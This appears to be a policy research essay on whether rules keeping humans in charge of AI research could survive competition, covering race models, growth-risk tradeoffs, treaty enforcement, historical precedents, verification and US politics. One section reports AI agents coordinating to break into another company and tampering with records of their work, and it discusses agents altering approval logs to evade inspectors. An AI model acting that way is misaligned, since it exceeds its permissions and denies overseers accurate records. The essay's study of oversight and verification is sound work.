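If one laboratory holds back, its rivals may feel less pressure and slow down too, or see a chance to win and speed up. In Gan's baseline, they slow down modestly. When one of three laboratories cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is about 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

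A laboratory that holds back alone thus does some good, but it bears the full loss and gets only part of the effect. Even that estimate depends on a large prize. With a smaller prize, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up.

Other economists find that mutual restraint can hold without a binding rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose whether to advance or to wait for safety research to catch up. They race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, so equally sensible firms might race in one industry and hold back in another. Faster progress in safety and greater concern for the future both favour holding back.

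In the middle range, a laboratory should race if it expects its rival to race, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. The claim that rivals will adopt autonomy anyway can therefore be true simply because people believe it.

The pressure also depends on whether firms can see what their rivals are doing. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether people still direct a laboratory's research, because a laboratory that has stopped reading what it approves still employs the same approvers.

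There is also some evidence from a game played by people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants didn't face regulators, employees or a real catastrophe, so the result is little help in estimating how often a laboratory would take such a risk. But it suggests that laboratories that are behind may be the most tempted to remove people.

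### Why states face a different choice

Slower economic growth can weaken a state's position, but only gradually. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and one grows 2.6 percentage points a year faster, the median gap in RAND's simulations. Its economy is about 29 per cent larger after ten years and 65 per cent larger after twenty. If the faster-growing country spends 3 per cent of GDP on its armed forces, the slower one would have to spend 3.9 per cent to match it after ten years and 5 per cent after twenty.

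That would be expensive, but the slower country would have years to notice and change its rule. A rule that applied only to research would probably also reduce growth by less than RAND's gap, which includes the effect of AI workers in every other job. If the rule slowed annual growth by half a percentage point, the faster economy would be only 10 per cent larger after twenty years, and the slower country could match the faster one's military budget by spending 3.3 per cent of its own GDP.

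Copying weakens the pressure further. If the leader grows 4.6 per cent a year and the follower can use all of the leader's discoveries five years later, the follower's income settles at about 20 per cent below the leader's instead of falling further behind every year. The follower can also import products designed by autonomous AI researchers, such as medicines, without using such researchers itself, although it has to pay the inventor and depends on the leader agreeing to sell.

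A leading country may even have a reason to share its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes an agreement in which the country behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The agreement doesn't need a court to enforce it, because each side does better by keeping to it. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of this work, the leader has an incentive to make the offer if the other country isn't too close behind.

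Military research is the hardest case, because states don't publish or sell their most important results. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might use very rapid AI progress to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A five-year delay that would be tolerable in medicine could then be dangerous. The risk of falling behind militarily, which has little to do with GDP, is the strongest reason for a state to reject human direction.

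However, Chan and colleagues point out that rivals who foresee such a lead might attack first or threaten to. A state that adopts autonomous research for its security could therefore become less secure before it gains any advantage from the research. They add that the spread of AI technology could preserve the balance of power between states, and that a lead in defensive technology might make conflict less likely.

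How a trailing state responds depends on its relationship with the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state is weak, it waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, it deploys early for a chance to win. So the pressure to drop human direction should be strong between military rivals with similar capabilities and much weaker for an ally that can share the leader's results.

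### What developers and governments have done

Anthropic's conduct most clearly supports the argument. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves almost the same way, taking full precautions only when it is far enough ahead.

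Anthropic says it expects that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up. It also says it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so and could prove it. This reasoning fits the race models well, but it is also convenient for a company that earns money by continuing, so Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its explanation.

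Developers have sometimes paused training despite this pressure. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working separately on security tests, coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

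Halting all progress for two weeks would shrink a lead by the same amount as progressing 10 per cent more slowly for 20 weeks. These pauses covered only part of each company's work, so the loss was probably smaller. Even so, two close competitors accepted delays without a binding rule, which counts against the claim that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down.

But the pauses are weak evidence of how a permanent rule would fare. They were short, and most followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. A company that has lost control of its agents has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits, worried customers and the safety of its systems. A permanent rule would have to hold up under pressure to move faster, even in months when nothing goes wrong.

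In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* summarises his proposal as slowing the growth of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

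That choice fits the argument, because evaluators barely slow a laboratory down and it can accept them without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic left the slowdown itself to agreements with others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. The replies make it less certain that every rival would race whatever the others did, but nobody committed to a slower pace.

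The US government has refused to impose one. CBS News reported in September 2026 that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The remark shows which policy he prefers, but not whether he fears slower growth, a military rival or something else, so we can't infer from it how much a smaller acceleration penalty would change his mind.

Days later, six technology executives joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast a company develops AI. In Gan's model, it leaves every laboratory with the same reward for speed as before. Audits can still reduce the danger if they lead companies to do more safety work. If every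 laboratory raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the share used for research would rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

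## Whether a small penalty would let restrictions last

Competition can push laboratories and states to drop human direction of research even if they would all be better off keeping it. That pressure should ease if a rule requiring human direction sacrifices little growth, so a small acceleration penalty might let the rule last. But the rule should last only if it is worth the growth lost, so it helps to know first how much growth a society should be willing to give up.

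### How much growth is worth giving up

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v < g

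where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the left side is 6 per cent and AI is worth using. If the risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent and society should never start.

As people get richer, v rises, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on their risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, society should keep going for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent.

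Jones's second model suits a rule about research better, because it compares two permanent growth rates and treats the danger as a single event. In it, consumption grows 2 per cent a year without AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for faster growth. The last two columns give Jones's results, and the other two apply his formula to smaller gains.

| Risk aversion | Growth rises to 2.5% | Growth rises to 4.6% | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite |
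|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 3.4% | 15% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Median growth in RAND's Agent World is 4.6 per cent. At a risk aversion of 2, a society should keep people in charge if autonomous AI researchers would add more than 2.9 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If keeping people in charge lowers growth by only half a percentage point, an added risk of 0.8 points is enough to justify it.

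Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 per cent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because avoiding ordinary deaths and avoiding extinction are the same kind of benefit. This is a serious argument against human direction, but the rule would probably delay medical advances rather than prevent them. With growth still at 2 per cent and autonomous researchers halving the death rate immediately, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 26 per cent if human-directed research would never achieve the same reduction, but only 4.6 per cent if it would take ten years longer.

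Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. A rule that cut growth by half a percentage point for ten years would cost a little over a quarter of a year's GDP during that decade. The benefit would match that cost if the rule lowered everyone's chance of dying by about a quarter of a percentage point, though a full account would also include the income lost after the decade.

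Jones's baseline supports spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, but much less if the spending doesn't work well. The case for human direction also depends on how well it works. Nobody has measured how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so accepting even a tiny growth penalty might not reduce the risk at all. The risk also depends on how developers build AI, which is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with set odds.

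A poorer country could also reasonably reject a penalty that a rich one would willingly accept. At a risk aversion of 2, somebody with half the average American's consumption has a v of only 2.5. For growth of 10 per cent, that person should accept a risk of up to 4 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent for the average American.

### Why a cost worth paying may go unpaid

Waiting has its own value if it reveals how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. If the technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that adopted it can't go back.

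In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared after 20 years, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and after 40 years to 3 per cent. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to stop using it. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, no sector adopts it for about 18 years under their formula, and the last one does so after a little over 40. If it adds 1.8 points, the last sector waits almost 60 years.

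A better technology may need to spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's power, and a delay of a few years hardly reduces the long-run gains when they are huge. A large acceleration penalty could then be a reason for more caution. This result depends on the damage being large and on society learning about the danger whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less from a long wait.

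A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. Suppose a firm in the most dangerous sector bears damage worth 2.2 times its output, when the full damage is five times its output. It then switches after about 31 years instead of 43, even though it fully understands the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology could close the gap if the government can set a different rate for each sector. If it can't, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen still helps. For research, that might mean requiring human direction in AI and virology but not in battery design.

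### When a treaty keeps itself

No authority can tax a state for breaking a treaty the way a government can tax a firm. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which treaties would survive without an enforcer, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are ten states. Each state that keeps a rule gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, but loses 1.5 by keeping it. If all ten keep it, each has a net gain of 8.5. But no state will keep it alone, because it would have a net loss of 0.5. Two states can make a treaty worth 0.5 to each of them, and if either one leaves, the other stops as well. A third state gets 2 by staying outside and only 1.5 by joining, so the treaty ends up with two members and eight free riders.

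If the penalty is cut from 1.5 to 1.1, the treaty still has two members. If it is cut below 1, each state gains from its own restraint and doesn't need a treaty. States therefore need a treaty unless the penalty is smaller than the protection each gets from its own compliance.

AI research may be easier to restrict if only two states can do the dangerous work, because a treaty between them would cover every capable state. The United States and China might manage an agreement that ten equally capable states could not, at least until others catch up.

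Members can also punish a state that leaves, for example by refusing to sell it chips. A state then stays in the treaty as long as

b + t > c + a

where b is the safety it gains from its own restraint, t is what the other members would withhold if it left, c is the growth it loses under the rule, and a is the extra advantage of moving ahead while the others hold back. Take some invented values, in per cent of GDP a year. With b at 0.3, t at 0.4, c at 0.5 and a at 0.1, the state stays. If a rises to 2 because a short lead has become decisive, it leaves, although the rule costs no more growth than before.

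A small penalty therefore makes a rule last only if the penalty stays small as AI improves and three other conditions hold. Anyone who breaks the rule alone must gain little by doing so, others must be able to see the breach, and the people who lose from the rule must not be able to block it.

### Three restrictions that have lasted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, comes closest to meeting all these conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so the United States had no reason to cheat. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and paid poorer countries to switch, and eventually every country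 in the United Nations joined.

Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs, and chemical companies could make money by selling the replacements. Outsiders could also detect breaches by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. In research, a human-directed laboratory isn't a perfect substitute for an autonomous one if autonomy is faster, whereas a refrigerator cools just as well with another gas. Removing a human approver also leaves no similar trace for outsiders to measure. The cost of replacing the chemicals fell over time, but the acceleration penalty is likely to rise.

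Limits on editing heritable human genes are a closer match because they restrict what scientists do. At least 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. People have given up little under these limits, since most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived, but the breach became public only after the girls were born.

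Breaking that rule brings little power. An edited child takes decades to grow up and doesn't help anyone edit the next one faster, while a better AI researcher can start work on its successor at once. The rule also hasn't yet been tested by a safe and useful form of editing. Some US companies began raising money in 2025 to develop one, so the rule may become harder to maintain.

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted despite a more noticeable penalty. A 2014 review by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that such crops raised yields by 22 per cent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. The only one that European farmers grow on any scale is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case against Europe's approval delays in 2006, but most European countries still don't grow the crops.

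Europe could keep this up partly because it imports modified soya for its livestock. It gets much of the benefit of other countries' technology without using it at home, and a country with human-directed research could do the same by importing medicines. But some of the research moved away. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012. In December 2025, European negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods. The comparison is weakest on security, because lower maize yields don't put a country at risk of losing a war, as slower research might.

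| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Heritable gene editing | Modified crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cost at first | Yes | Yes, for most families | Moderate |
| Cost stays small | Yes, it fell | Unclear | Mostly |
| Little gain from breaking the rule alone | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes |
| Breaches are visible | Yes, in the air | Often only if someone talks | Yes, by testing a seed |
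| Losers can't block the rule | Yes, once substitutes existed | Yes, so far | Yes, within Europe |

In all three cases, anyone who broke the rule alone gained little, so the cases don't show that a rule that imposes only a small burden can last when the first to break it might gain a decisive lead.

### Whether the penalty is small, and for how long

Current evidence gives the claim some initial support. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace with people still directing the research, and agents left alone on open-ended questions wrote papers that reviewers rejected. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. While agents need that much help, a rule requiring people to provide it slows research only slightly.

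The evidence that the penalty would not be small comes from tasks that a computer can score, where agents already do well without human approval. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI predicted better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. If AI becomes better at this in general, people will slow research down even when they choose carefully, because they will sometimes choose worse ideas than AI would.

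It is harder to argue that the penalty will stay small. Agrawal and colleagues make the best case, since they expect science to keep needing human judgment, which they define broadly as the ability to see what a fact or a possible outcome means in practice and for people's values. People may stay better than AI at this long after AI writes better code than they do. A government could also keep the penalty small by reserving fewer decisions for people as AI improves.

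But people may not have the ten years that Agrawal and colleagues assume when the restrictions apply to AI research. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once human approval becomes the main delay, every further improvement in AI raises the growth penalty. Reserving fewer decisions for people would then solve the growth problem, but only by giving up some of the control that the rule was meant to protect.

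In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule whose penalty grows in this way. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by at most half. The real delay would be shorter, because older models can keep working during the wait.

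If a generation took only two weeks, the 14-day wait would double the cycle and a 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. Under the 90-day rule, no company could then build more than about four successive generations a year. Amodei intends the wait to work as a speed limit, so it slows development little until AI starts improving itself quickly. That small initial effect can help such a rule get adopted, but it is almost no evidence of whether a company would still obey the rule once it caused long delays.

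### What the first to break the rule would gain

A company or state that breaks a rule everyone else keeps can gain a great deal. The hopeful view is that the gain would be brief, because competitors copy methods and open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The rule-breaker would also suffer from any catastrophe it caused. If customers are slow to switch as well, a company that breaks the rule takes a legal risk for a few months of better sales.

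Anthropic's own statements suggest that a few months are valuable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Before the company sold shares to the public, it also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show how large the loss would be.

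Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning in November when it announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The company moved more than 100 people to safety work, and The Straits Times reports that it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems during the delay. The company therefore got some useful work out of that time.

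The hopeful view fails if AI research speeds itself up. A four-month lead then represents more progress as time passes, and copying an old method doesn't close the gap. The hopeful view is weakest for rival armies, because they keep their results secret. In the treaty inequality, *a* can become large even if the penalty is still modest when the whole world keeps the rule.

### Whether anyone could see a breach

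Somebody tempted to cheat compares the gain with the expected punishment. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of being caught × punishment > gain

If the punishment for cheating is $5 billion and the gain is $500 million, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in ten to deter cheating. If the gain rises to $4 billion, they need to catch four in five, and if it rises above $5 billion, even catching every cheat isn't enough. The best argument that a small growth penalty helps a rule last is that cheating then gains little, so rough inspection is enough to deter it.

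Human direction is unusually hard to inspect because it concerns who makes decisions inside a company. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how companies use AI in important research decisions and who oversees it. They also suggest stationing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, citing US nuclear and bank regulation as models.

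Such inspection could work if every job run on a company's chips had an approval record naming the project, the plan and the person who approved it. An inspector could compare the computing power listed in those records with the total the company used. If 1 per cent of jobs lacked approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time.

That would catch missing approvals but not careless ones. Timestamps would help detect carelessness, since someone who approves 400 experiments in a working day spends little more than a minute on each. Including deliberately flawed proposals would show whether the approver was really judging them. The records would also have to be kept where the agents couldn't alter them. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work in the Hugging Face break-in. If agents tampered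 with approval records, a company could break the rule without any of its managers intending to.

Small breaches could matter too. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. One per cent of that is 200,000, far more than the staff of any AI company. So inspectors who could account for 99 per cent of the computing power might miss a large autonomous laboratory.

Inspectors checking an agreement between states can't rely on a company's goodwill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The layers could make cheating hard even if some of them failed, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. *Verification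 for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states can agree at all may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance.

Inspectors can use chips to measure how much computing a project uses, and perhaps to tell what kind of work it is, but not to tell whether a person chose the question. To verify human direction, they would depend mostly on interviews, approval records and employees willing to report a sham. A limit on computing power or a compulsory wait between models would be much easier to verify, though it would also slow laboratories where people were fully in charge.

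METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic show that a company can let outsiders in without stopping work. But Anthropic could redact what METR published, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. An inspector enforcing a law would need access that the company couldn't withdraw.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 14-day wait yet. Tech Trenches points out that safety, security and alignment work are exempt, and that the company decides which work counts as safety. The same research can easily be both safety and capabilities work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and probably a better researcher.

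### Who could block the rule

Voters appear willing to accept some delay. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also cites a finding that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

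None of these questions mentioned a downside of restrictions or an autonomous AI researcher. People may support slower AI in general and still object when a particular treatment arrives years late. Some of the concern is also about the local effects of data centres. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

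The costs and benefits of the rule fall on different people. A few AI companies and their shareholders would lose a lot and know it, so they have a strong reason to lobby against it. The benefit, a somewhat lower chance of a disaster that may never happen, is spread over everyone. That usually favours the companies. But human researchers would gain from a rule that requires their work, and they could come to defend it as strongly as licensed professions defend licensing. The patients who would have had a medicine sooner can't lobby against the rule, because nobody knows who they are.

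The main obstacle in Washington is President Donald Trump, who opposes binding rules and could veto them. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They need only four more senators to reach the 60 votes that normally let a bill pass, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get them. Overriding a veto would take 11 more senators than the Democrats have, and up to 31 more representatives. Wiblin therefore expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents. These measures would make breaches of a later rule easier to detect.

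Several proposals go further, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the most relevant to human-directed research. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Its effect would depend on what counts as self-improving, since people and AI already work together to improve the next model.

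A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to approve advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Landes adds that the bill would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a review process is running. Because that threshold measures the size of a training run, it would stop a large laboratory even if people directed everything there, but allow autonomous research with smaller models.

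Amodei asked Congress in November to impose the 60-to-90-day wait on every leading laboratory. The request fits the race models, because a company that has accepted a delay loses less if its competitors must accept one too. A mandatory wait could also favour the company that proposed it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow every developer except a favoured one.

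International commitments are even looser. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Sharing information about incidents may build some of the trust a treaty would need, but it doesn't restrict what either country's laboratories do.

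Several heads of state also issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied by demanding faster action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), the institute's director of policy, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Supporters of a rule have reason not to wait. Adopting it sacrifices the least while agents still need human help, and once agents don't, companies will have more to lose and more reason to fight it.
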